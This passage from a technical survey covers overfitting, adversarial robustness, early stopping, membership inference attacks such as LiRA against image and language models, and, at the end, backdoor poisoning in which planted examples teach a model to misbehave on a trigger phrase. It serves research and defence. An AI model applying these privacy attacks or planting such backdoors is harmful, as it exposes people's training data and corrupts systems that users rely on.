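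Hao and Zhang prove a general version. They call the average squared error the standard risk, and the average squared error under the worst allowed perturbation the adversarial risk. Under known conditions for benign overfitting, the standard risk of the minimum-norm fit tends to zero as the number of examples grows, while its adversarial risk grows without bound, however small the allowed perturbations are. The noise variance must be large compared with the total variance of the irrelevant features divided by the number of examples. This quotient is 0.0001 in the example.

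The effect disappears without label noise. Hao and Zhang explain that the minimum-norm fit is then a projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs. Projection cannot increase the norm of the weights, so the fitted model is no more sensitive than the true function, even though it fits every training label exactly.

A similar result holds for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. These networks are so wide that training barely changes any single weight, and they behave almost like models that are linear in their parameters. Most practical networks change more during training, so the proof does not cover them.

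### What a ridge penalty can fix

Ridge regression discourages large weights by adding a penalty, λ times the squared weight norm, to the average squared training error. It is the linear counterpart of weight decay. In the example with a million irrelevant features, a small penalty is very effective.

| Penalty λ | Label noise left unfitted | Weight norm | Standard risk | Adversarial risk at a = 0.5 |
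|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 0.00002 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 1.4 | 0.00001 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.28 |

A penalty of 0.001 lowers both risks because it leaves most of the noise unfitted and barely affects the useful weight. At 0.1, the penalty shrinks the useful weight by about 9%, and both risks are higher than at 0.01.

The penalty works so well here because the useful feature varies far more than any irrelevant one. Hao and Zhang's second theorem covers cases without such a clear division, where both the variances and the true weights decline slowly from the strongest direction to the weakest. They prove that in these cases, with any ridge penalty, either the adversarial risk grows without limit as the number of examples grows, or the standard risk becomes ever larger relative to that of the minimum-norm fit.

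Hao and Zhang describe this as a proof that the two risks cannot both be small, where "small" for the standard risk means small relative to that of the minimum-norm fit. That fit's standard risk tends to zero, so another model's can be many times larger and still tend to zero. The theorem therefore shows that improving robustness reduces accuracy relative to the minimum-norm fit, but it does not rule out a penalty that makes both risks small in absolute terms. Hao and Zhang also identify an exception in which the true weights are very small and a stronger penalty can lower the adversarial risk without this loss of accuracy.

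### More data can make overfitting worse

Results about the minimum-norm fit leave open whether another way of fitting every label would be safer. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that no such method can be fully safe in the setting they study, where the inputs have a fixed number of dimensions, the true function is smooth, and the labels contain random noise. Without an attacker, methods that fit every label exactly can learn as fast as any others. With an attacker, their risk has an extra term. For each input, this term is the largest squared noise among the training examples the attacker can reach, after subtracting from each noise value whatever error the fit allows on that example.

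This extra term grows with the amount of data. With normally distributed noise, one training example within reach adds the noise variance on average, a hundred add about 8 times as much, and 10,000 add about 16 times as much. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A model allowed to miss its labels by a large enough margin avoids the problem and can be as robust as any method, up to a constant factor.

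The theorem applies to any model that fits the labels closely enough, including a deep network, but it considers the worst possible perturbation. A model can fit a noisy label with a spike so narrow that a gradient-based attack would miss it. A real attacker may therefore do less damage than in the worst case, unless they know where the training examples are.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argue that fitting noise makes small models more fragile than large ones, even though large models fit noise easily. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. For a linear model, this is the weight norm.

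Suppose a model with p parameters trains on n examples with d dimensions each. If its average squared training error is below the noise variance σ² by at least ε, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

(ε / σ) × √(nd / p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels normally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. By this formula, a model with 60,000 parameters that fits noisy labels would have to be about 28 times as steep as one with 47 million.

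The proof bounds the probability that a smooth function matches random labels. For many distributions of high-dimensional inputs, the outputs of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L cluster tightly around their average, a property known as isoperimetry. The function therefore matches n random labels of +1 and −1 with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the formula.

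Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters can be enough. In high dimensions, random training inputs usually lie far apart, so a function can have a separate gentle bump at each one, with its height set by the label. Storing the positions and heights takes n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they replace the 784 dimensions with an estimated 15 to 150. The law then predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion, more than robustly trained networks had at the time. They call these comparisons highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right number of dimensions and partly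 because the experiments used the maximum norm while the law uses the Euclidean norm.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves versions of the law for models with several outputs, for some kinds of dependent data and for a wider range of input distributions. But even a large model cannot always fit the data smoothly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that for some distributions the Lipschitz constant must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), regardless of the number of parameters. When there are very many inputs with few dimensions, examples with different noisy labels end up close together, so any function that fits them all must be steep. This agrees with Peng and Yang's finding that more data can make overfitting more harmful.

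### Where the two results conflict

Hao and Zhang write that their results disprove a conjecture suggested by the law of robustness, that a model with more parameters can both overfit benignly and be more robust. Their theorems do not contradict the law itself, because the law gives a minimum steepness for every possible fit, while Hao and Zhang study the fit that training finds. The law implies that a model with too few parameters must be steep, but not that training a larger one will produce a smooth fit.

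For linear models the two results can agree. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so p equals d and the ratio nd/p equals n, however many features the developer adds. If the inputs vary equally in every direction and have a typical length of 1, the law requires a weight norm of at least about σ√n for an exact fit, and the formula for the minimum-norm fit also gives σ√n. Adding features does not help because it also adds directions in which an attacker can move the input.

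The disagreement is sharper for wide two-layer networks, whose parameter count does not depend only on the input dimension. Hao and Zhang assume networks with far more than nd parameters, so the law allows a smooth fit, yet they prove that gradient descent finds a vulnerable one. By contrast, Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who found that some NTK models achieve the law's smoothness once they have about nd parameters, while random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stay sensitive at every size. Even in these simplified models, robustness therefore depends on the architecture and the inputs as well as on size.

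The two papers also measure different things. The Lipschitz constant depends on the function's steepest point, while the adversarial risk is an average over inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an extremely small average squared gradient, so a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that an attacker can exploit typical inputs. Hao and Zhang's result is more worrying because it concerns the average adversarial risk.

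Bubeck and Sellke leave open how steepness and training error relate to robust performance on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives one such relation. Suppose the noise variance is 0.04, the average squared training error is 0.01, and an attacker can change any output by at most 0.05. Under attack, the average squared error is at most (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225 on the training data, but at least 0.04 on new data. A developer who measures robustness on the training data would therefore overestimate it. But the gap is weak evidence of brittleness, because the 0.04 is the noise in the new labels, which no model can predict.

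Hao and Zhang's theorems and the law of robustness both require label noise. Bubeck and Sellke explain that without it, a smooth function might fit the data perfectly. The law also does not apply if training ends before the error falls below the noise level.

### Fitting clean labels

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this role for label noise. The researchers analyse a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial images made of several patches, where one patch contains a signal that determines the class and the others contain random noise. They prove that adversarial training can reduce the training loss under attack to almost zero and still give a low adversarial error on new images, provided the signal is strong enough compared with the noise.

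The attacker's limit must also be smaller than the strength of the signal. If the limit is half the signal's strength, the exponent in Zhang and colleagues' error bound shrinks to a quarter of its size without an attack. A bound of e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion, becomes e^(−5), or 0.7%. They report that experiments on artificial data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with the theory.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with Hao and Zhang's, but the settings differ. Zhang and colleagues train on attacked inputs, and the noise in their theory is in the images, while every label is correct. Their proof therefore doesn't show that a transformer can fit wrong labels and remain robust. A direct test would be to train a large modern network on data with increasing shares of wrong labels and measure its adversarial error, but such tests still seem scarce. Sanyal and colleagues provide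 the clearest measurements, on small networks and handwritten digits.

Clean labels do not guarantee robustness either. The linear weapon filter was easy to attack even though its weight norm was only 1 and the example involved no overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues construct a task without label noise in which every straight boundary that fits the data leaves some inputs vulnerable, but a more complex boundary leaves none. They suggest that ordinary training favours boundaries that are too simple. To support this, they trained ResNet-50 on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and summed the logits within each broader category. This model had a lower adversarial error than one trained only on the broad categories at every attack size they tested.

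The claim that overfitted models are easier to manipulate is therefore best supported for models that fit label noise. Checking whether a model does this requires looking at which labels it fits. The gap between training and test accuracy is a poor substitute, because a model trained on too few examples can have a wide gap even when every label is correct.

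## How long to train: early stopping and robust overfitting

Networks tend to learn the patterns that many examples share before they fit individual wrong labels, so a developer can try to stop training in between, which is called early stopping. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and keeps the one that does best on a validation set of labelled examples held out of training. The best number of epochs depends on whether the developer measures accuracy on unaltered inputs or under attack.

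### Ordinary training with noisy labels

Large networks may not need early stopping if only ordinary accuracy matters. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 of cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label, and their accuracy barely declined after that.

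Boncoraglio and Zdeborová got a similar result when they randomized the labels of some cats and dogs instead of using cars, and when they changed the loss and the learning rate schedule. The test with cats and dogs matters because cars look so different that a network might fit their labels without disturbing the boundary between cats and dogs.

To find out when this can happen, they analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly. A fixed function called a kernel measures a new input's similarity to each training example, and the model predicts the input's label from a weighted sum of these similarities. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training labels follow a linear rule, except for a fraction ε set by coin toss.

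When the inputs have many dimensions, the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. A linear part, with strength μ₁², learns the shared rule. The other part, with strength μ⋆², matches each example only with itself, so it can fit a random label with almost no effect on other inputs. Early stopping helps only if the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ exceeds

c(ε) = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This limit is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%, so more kernels benefit from early stopping as the labels get noisier. Below the limit, test error keeps falling until the model fits every label. At the limit, the fully trained model has a lower test error than any other kernel of this type achieves at any stopping time.

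The gain from early stopping can be small. For a kernel with a ratio of 0.73, stopping early helps when more than 26% of the labels are random, but only by a few tenths of a percentage point over most of the range plotted. Where it helps, a well-chosen ridge penalty does slightly better.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová contrast their results with theories of shallow networks by Han and colleagues (2025) and by Montanari and Urbani (2025), in which fitting noisy labels eventually makes predictions worse. Those theories match the experiment's results for shallow networks but not for deep ones. The kernel analysis proves that training to the end can be best, but it does not explain the deep networks, because they learn their own measure of similarity while a kernel's is fixed.

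The experiment also measured error only on unaltered photographs. Sanyal and colleagues found that fitting wrong labels can raise adversarial error with little effect on ordinary test error, so a developer who expects attacks cannot conclude from this experiment that long training is safe.

When early stopping does help, finding the right moment normally requires validation examples with reliable labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a rule that uses only the network's predictions on its training data. The rule computes a quantity that is zero when a prediction is completely uncertain or completely certain, and stops training when the average peaks. With small networks on MNIST, the peak came before memorization when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, and the rule did about as well as established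 rules. With 60% or more wrong, it lost much more accuracy than those rules.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training makes early stopping far more important, even with uncorrupted labels. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255. They cut the learning rate tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

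They found the same decline on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The limit was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy at its peak | Robust accuracy at the end | Ordinary accuracy at the robust peak | Ordinary accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
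| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet results come from training a published network further, and they fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. On the other three datasets, ordinary accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell.

Early stopping also accounted for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES, a later algorithm that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on unaltered and altered inputs. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a large improvement over plain PGD training. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training by keeping its best checkpoint. When they ran TRADES to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

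Larger networks still show robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained. The attack's strength matters more. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is more severe at larger perturbation limits, such as 8/255, and fairly mild at 2/255.

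### The random-label test

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute the decline to training images that a given architecture cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 60 times, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy from each run. Under attack, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, which they call unlearnable, and correctly classified another 21,899, which they call learnable.

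Lee and Chung then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and ran PGD training again. The network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on these images with the shuffled labels. Its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of the same number of learnable images instead, robust test accuracy became much worse.

Shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn, so the network must have memorized them. Because the correct labels produced the same curve, the network probably memorized those too and learned little from them that applies to new images. Correct labels can therefore do the same damage as noise when the network is too limited to learn the images any other way.

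The number of unlearnable images depends on the network. A larger network, WRN-34-10, left only 1,559 of the images unlearnable, while the smaller MobileNet-V2 left 8,979, so the test does not show that anything is wrong with the images themselves. The network also memorized these images in both runs, so the test does not prove that memorizing them causes the decline. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which Lee and Chung built training sets with between 0% and 20% unlearnable images and found that the decline grew with the share.

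The result for learnable images is harder to interpret because shuffling their labels both removes useful examples and adds misleading ones. Deleting the images instead would measure only the effect of losing useful examples.

Memorization mostly reduced the network's margin for error. Between the peak and the end of PGD training, about 10% of the test images lost their robustness and 3% gained it. The final network still correctly classified the unaltered versions of more than 95% of the images that lost robustness.

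### More data and softer labels

Most standard remedies for overfitting do no better than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tested several with a smaller network on CIFAR-10, choosing the best strength for each. Early stopping alone gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%.

| Remedy | Highest robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% |
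| Cutout (hiding part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

For the last row, an ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 additional images. The extra data raised the peak considerably, but robust accuracy fluctuated so much late in training that the developer still had to pick a good checkpoint.

Generated images are another source of data. In Lee and Chung's list of published networks, a ResNet-18 that Gowal and colleagues trained with generated images reaches 58.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is a good result for a small network, but we can't tell from the final accuracy alone whether the extra images kept robust accuracy from declining late in training.

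Softer labels can prevent the decline if they are soft on the right examples. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a robust teacher's probabilities on attacked images. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five versions of this method. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which for ten classes ranges from 0 (certain) to 2.3 (all classes equally likely).

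| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Students' average accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Students' average decline from peak to end | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The less robust teacher produced more robust students. Lee and Chung argue that a confident teacher pushes the student to match answers it cannot reach robustly, so the student memorizes noise in the images. An uncertain teacher removes most of that pressure. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, but across a wider set of public models used as teachers, the students' robustness rose with the teacher's entropy. Since AutoAttack's DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, large logits alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

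These results may not apply to ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label equally. The teacher checkpoint also matters. When Lee and Chung used an earlier copy of the same network as the teacher, its most robust checkpoint reduced the student's overfitting, but its final checkpoint increased it.

Changing the form of adversarial training may also help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, a method whose best and last checkpoints perform similarly. With early stopping, BETA-AT was only about as robust as the standard methods, so its advantage is that the developer does not have to find the right epoch to stop at.

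### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training, which saves time by using the fast gradient sign method instead of PGD, can also fail through catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images exposes this failure, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images. A smaller attack step prevented catastrophic overfitting in their single-step training, but robust overfitting still gradually lowered robust accuracy from 46.3% to 40.2%.

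Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run with more frequent checkpoints, this accuracy fell from 44% to 11% in 100 batches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The attack used in training had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images.

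Pan also measured training loss and robustness along a straight line between robust weights and collapsed ones. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimizing the loss therefore did little to move the weights back.

Weight averaging provides a way to recover. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, and in Pan's experiments each update moved the average 0.05% of the way towards the current weights. After 100 batches, the new weights make up only about 5% of the average, so a sudden collapse barely changes it. The network with the averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD while the one with the current weights failed.

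Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on a validation set drops too far. He combined it with a single-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on unaltered and altered images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack with resets averaged 50.45% over four runs. Resetting did not fix plain single-step training. Pan attributes this to a steady drift in the weights that eventually shifts their average too.

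These tests do not show whether averaging prevents robust overfitting. The decline in robust accuracy lasts for dozens of epochs, so an average dominated by the last few thousand updates would probably lose accuracy too.

Another approach, weight perturbation, slightly changes the weights during training so that the network learns to work despite such changes. Researchers have used it against both kinds of overfitting. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) uses it to break up shortcuts that let a network resist the training attack without becoming robust. Lin argues that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorizing particular training patterns too heavily. This may explain why some remedies work for more than one of them, but the failures still need different tests. *SORA* (2026) lists other fixes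 for catastrophic overfitting, including random starting points for the attack and adaptive step sizes during training.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest ordinary accuracy can easily choose one from after the decline in robustness. Yan, Huang and colleagues compared three optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026). They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and used a validation set to find its most robust checkpoint.

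| Optimizer | Ordinary accuracy, most robust checkpoint | Robust accuracy, most robust checkpoint | Ordinary accuracy, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.60% | 45.81% | 82.37% | 41.73% |
| AdamW | 65.18% | 39.64% | 69.22% | 38.63% |
| Muon | 78.04% | 43.86% | 85.74% | 43.68% |

With SGD, the standard optimizer for adversarial training, choosing the last checkpoint for its higher ordinary accuracy would lower robust accuracy by 4 points. With Muon, the last checkpoint is probably the better choice, because it gains almost 8 points of ordinary accuracy and loses only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. A developer should therefore record both accuracies for every checkpoint.

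The validation set can be small. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint, which had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so one can detect a decline of 8 points but can't reliably rank checkpoints that differ by 1.

But the validation attack has to be strong enough. During the collapse that Pan recorded, robust accuracy measured with 3-step PGD rose to 86%, so a developer who relied on that measurement would have chosen one of the least robust checkpoints of the run.

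## Memorised training data as a target for attackers

An attacker can exploit what a model has memorised without perturbing any input. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who shows that somebody's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. In poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker chose.

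### The simplest membership attack

In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training set. The attacker has the record and its correct label, and can query the model. A true positive is a member of the training set that the attacker correctly identifies, and a false positive is a record from outside the set that the attacker mistakes for a member. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, define the attacker's advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so random guessing has an advantage of zero.

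The simplest attack is to guess "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. Suppose a model has 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy. The attack detects every member but wrongly labels 80% of non-members as members. Its advantage is 20 percentage points, equal to the gap between training and test accuracy.

The general result covers any loss that lies between 0 and some maximum B. The attacker guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B, so the detection rate is 1 minus the average training loss divided by B, and the false positive rate is 1 minus the average loss on new data divided by B. Subtracting one from the other gives

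advantage = (average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / B

Counting each wrong answer as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0 gives the simple attack again. A model with a wide gap therefore always leaks some membership information. Hiding its scores doesn't prevent this, because the simple attack needs only the predicted label.

Yeom and colleagues also tested an attack that queries the model once and compares the loss with the average training loss. They used small image networks and equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be 50% precise. The attack's precision was 50.5% on MNIST, where the networks barely overfitted, 69.4% on CIFAR-10, and 87.4% on CIFAR-100, where they overfitted most. An earlier attack that required dozens of additional models did only somewhat better.

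Overfitting can also help an attacker who wants to fill in a missing field in a record, such as a patient's genotype. Such an attack worked on a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin, and it worked better the more the model overfitted. The same kind of attack could not reliably reveal whether a Netflix user had rated a particular film.

### Leaks without ordinary overfitting

Overfitting is sufficient for a membership attack, but Yeom and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. They prove that a malicious training program can often produce a model that generalizes almost as well as an honest one, yet reveals its training set to anyone who knows a secret key. In their experiments, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points, and with large enough networks the attacker's advantage was at least 90 points.

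Adversarial training can unintentionally leak which records a model was trained on. An attacker can perturb a record and guess "member" if the model still classifies it correctly. If the perturbation attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, the attacker's advantage equals the gap in robust accuracy between training and test data. For example, a network might have an ordinary accuracy of 100% on its training images and 86% on test images, but a robust accuracy of 95% and 50%. Guessing "member" whenever the model correctly classifies the unperturbed image would give an advantage of 14 points, while using perturbed images would give 45. Robust overfitting widens the gap in robust accuracy, so stopping adversarial training early should reduce the leak.

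Yeom and colleagues found that the attack with perturbations often beat the simple one, including when they used the simple one on ordinary networks. Another attack, which estimates how far a record is from the nearest class boundary, did even better on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 1,560 photographs of 12 people's faces. In many of the face tests, its advantage was around 80 points, which means guessing correctly 90% of the time. But each network trained on only about 390 of the photographs, far fewer than a real face classifier would use.

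The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the network couldn't learn to withstand perturbations even on its training images, so checking robustness gave the attacker little or no extra help. Adversarial training therefore seems most dangerous for privacy when a network becomes robust on its training data but not on new data.

### Why average advantage misleads

An attack with a respectable average advantage may be useless for identifying anyone. The simple attack with a 20-point advantage flags 80% of non-members as members, so if one candidate in 100 was in the training data, only about 1.2% of those it flags would be members.

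Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for each person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can expose anybody. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend judging an attack by its detection rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

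By this measure, attacks that apply one loss threshold to every record fail. Carlini and colleagues tried one on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, and it was right 60% of the time. But only 48% of the images it would most confidently call members, the 1% with the lowest loss, were members. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. Easy images have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) warns that most attacks that don't correct for difficulty have this flaw.

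The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) makes the correction separately for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target, on random halves of a dataset, so any given record is in the training data of about half of them. For each record, the attacker collects the shadow models' probabilities p for the correct class and converts each one to ln(p / (1 − p)). These values approximately follow one normal distribution for models trained on the record and another for the rest. The attacker then calculates how many times more probable the target's value is under the first distribution than under the second.

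Suppose the distribution for an unusual photograph is N(4,1) with the photograph in training and N(0,1) without it, while the distributions for an ordinary photograph are N(5.2,1) and N(5,1). If the target's value is 3.5 for the unusual photograph, the likelihood ratio is about 400, which is strong evidence of membership. If its value is 5.5 for the ordinary one, the ratio is only 1.08. An attack using a single loss threshold would rank the ordinary photograph as the more likely member, because the target is more confident about it.

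The table compares four attacks on CIFAR-10. The accuracy column assumes equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | Accuracy | Detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Confident guesses about outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| A separate loss threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The second attack has the lowest accuracy, but only LiRA detects more members at the strict setting. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 99% of the candidates LiRA labelled as members at that setting would actually be members. If only one candidate in 100 was a member, that share would fall to just under half. LiRA used 256 shadow models, which is practical for CIFAR-10 because each takes about six minutes to train.

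The gap between training and test accuracy is a poor guide to how exposed a network's training data is. Overfitted networks tended to be easier to attack, but Carlini and colleagues found that attacks on some networks with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in how often they detected training examples. At very low false positive rates, CIFAR-10 networks with 90% test accuracy were easier to attack than ImageNet networks with 65%, although both had 100% training accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the more accurate ones were easier to attack.

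Some training examples are much easier to detect than others. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images at a time to the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how far apart LiRA's two distributions were for each image. Correctly labelled images from another source were somewhat easier to detect than typical CIFAR-10 images. Images with random labels were much easier to detect, because a network is unlikely to give the wrong label confidently unless it was trained on that image with that label.

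Later work still focuses on individual records and low false positive rates. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also reports that setting a threshold for each example makes attacks much stronger. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) describes a method that improves the detection rate at low false positive rates by more than 25% over strong existing attacks. The method is meant for auditors, who need to avoid falsely reporting that a model was trained on somebody's data.

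### Language models and single-pass training

Large language models are harder targets. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data for fewer epochs, so each document leaves a weaker trace. Some recent attacks therefore combine evidence from many documents to test whether a whole dataset was in the training data.

Weak attacks may also explain the poor results, since few researchers can train many shadow models of this size. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. On models trained for one epoch on the amount of text that a standard scaling rule recommends, LiRA beat random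 guessing only modestly, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.70.

Training repeatedly on the same data made the models easier to attack. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs. At the lowest false positive rates, however, detection rates were sometimes lower in later epochs than in earlier ones, so longer training helped an attacker on average but did not always make the attacker's most confident guesses more reliable.

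Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents it ranked as most likely to be members of one 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were. The other 287 are a tiny share of the roughly 7 million non-members, but an auditor who reported all 1,000 as members would be wrong 29% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 correctly identified documents. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest document, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference and extraction therefore measure different kinds of memorisation, and a successful membership attack does not mean that an attacker can recover the text.

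Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership inference attacks on language models. Hayes and colleagues explain that many of these studies used documents written after the model's training cutoff as non-members. An attack could then succeed by distinguishing newer documents from older ones, without detecting what the model had memorised.

### Why accurate models memorise rare cases

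A developer might want to prevent all memorisation, but this can reduce accuracy. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, give a standard measure of how far a model has memorised one example:

memorisation = P(correct when the example is in training) − P(correct when it is left out)

Each probability is an average over repeated training runs. If networks classify a photograph correctly 95% of the time when they train on it and 10% of the time when they don't, its memorisation score is 0.85.

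According to Carlini and colleagues, Feldman and later researchers have argued that the most accurate models may have to memorise some examples when a dataset contains many rare kinds of input. Suppose the weapon filter's training set contains one photograph of each of 500 unusual types of weapon. Each type makes up 0.01% of the photographs the filter will process in use, so together they make up 5%. If the filter learns each type from its single photograph, it can recognise that type when it appears again. If it instead ignores these one-off examples, it could lose up to 5 percentage points of accuracy.

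A classifier trained not to fit labelling mistakes is likely to miss some of these rare weapons too, just as Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained networks missed unusual images. The argument doesn't justify memorising every example, because the filter gains little from memorising one photograph when a million others show the same type of weapon. Memorising labelling mistakes doesn't help the model and can make it worse, and it still exposes the model to attack.

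### A few planted documents

A model that can learn from rare examples can also learn from a few that an attacker has planted. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples train the model to misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor because the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

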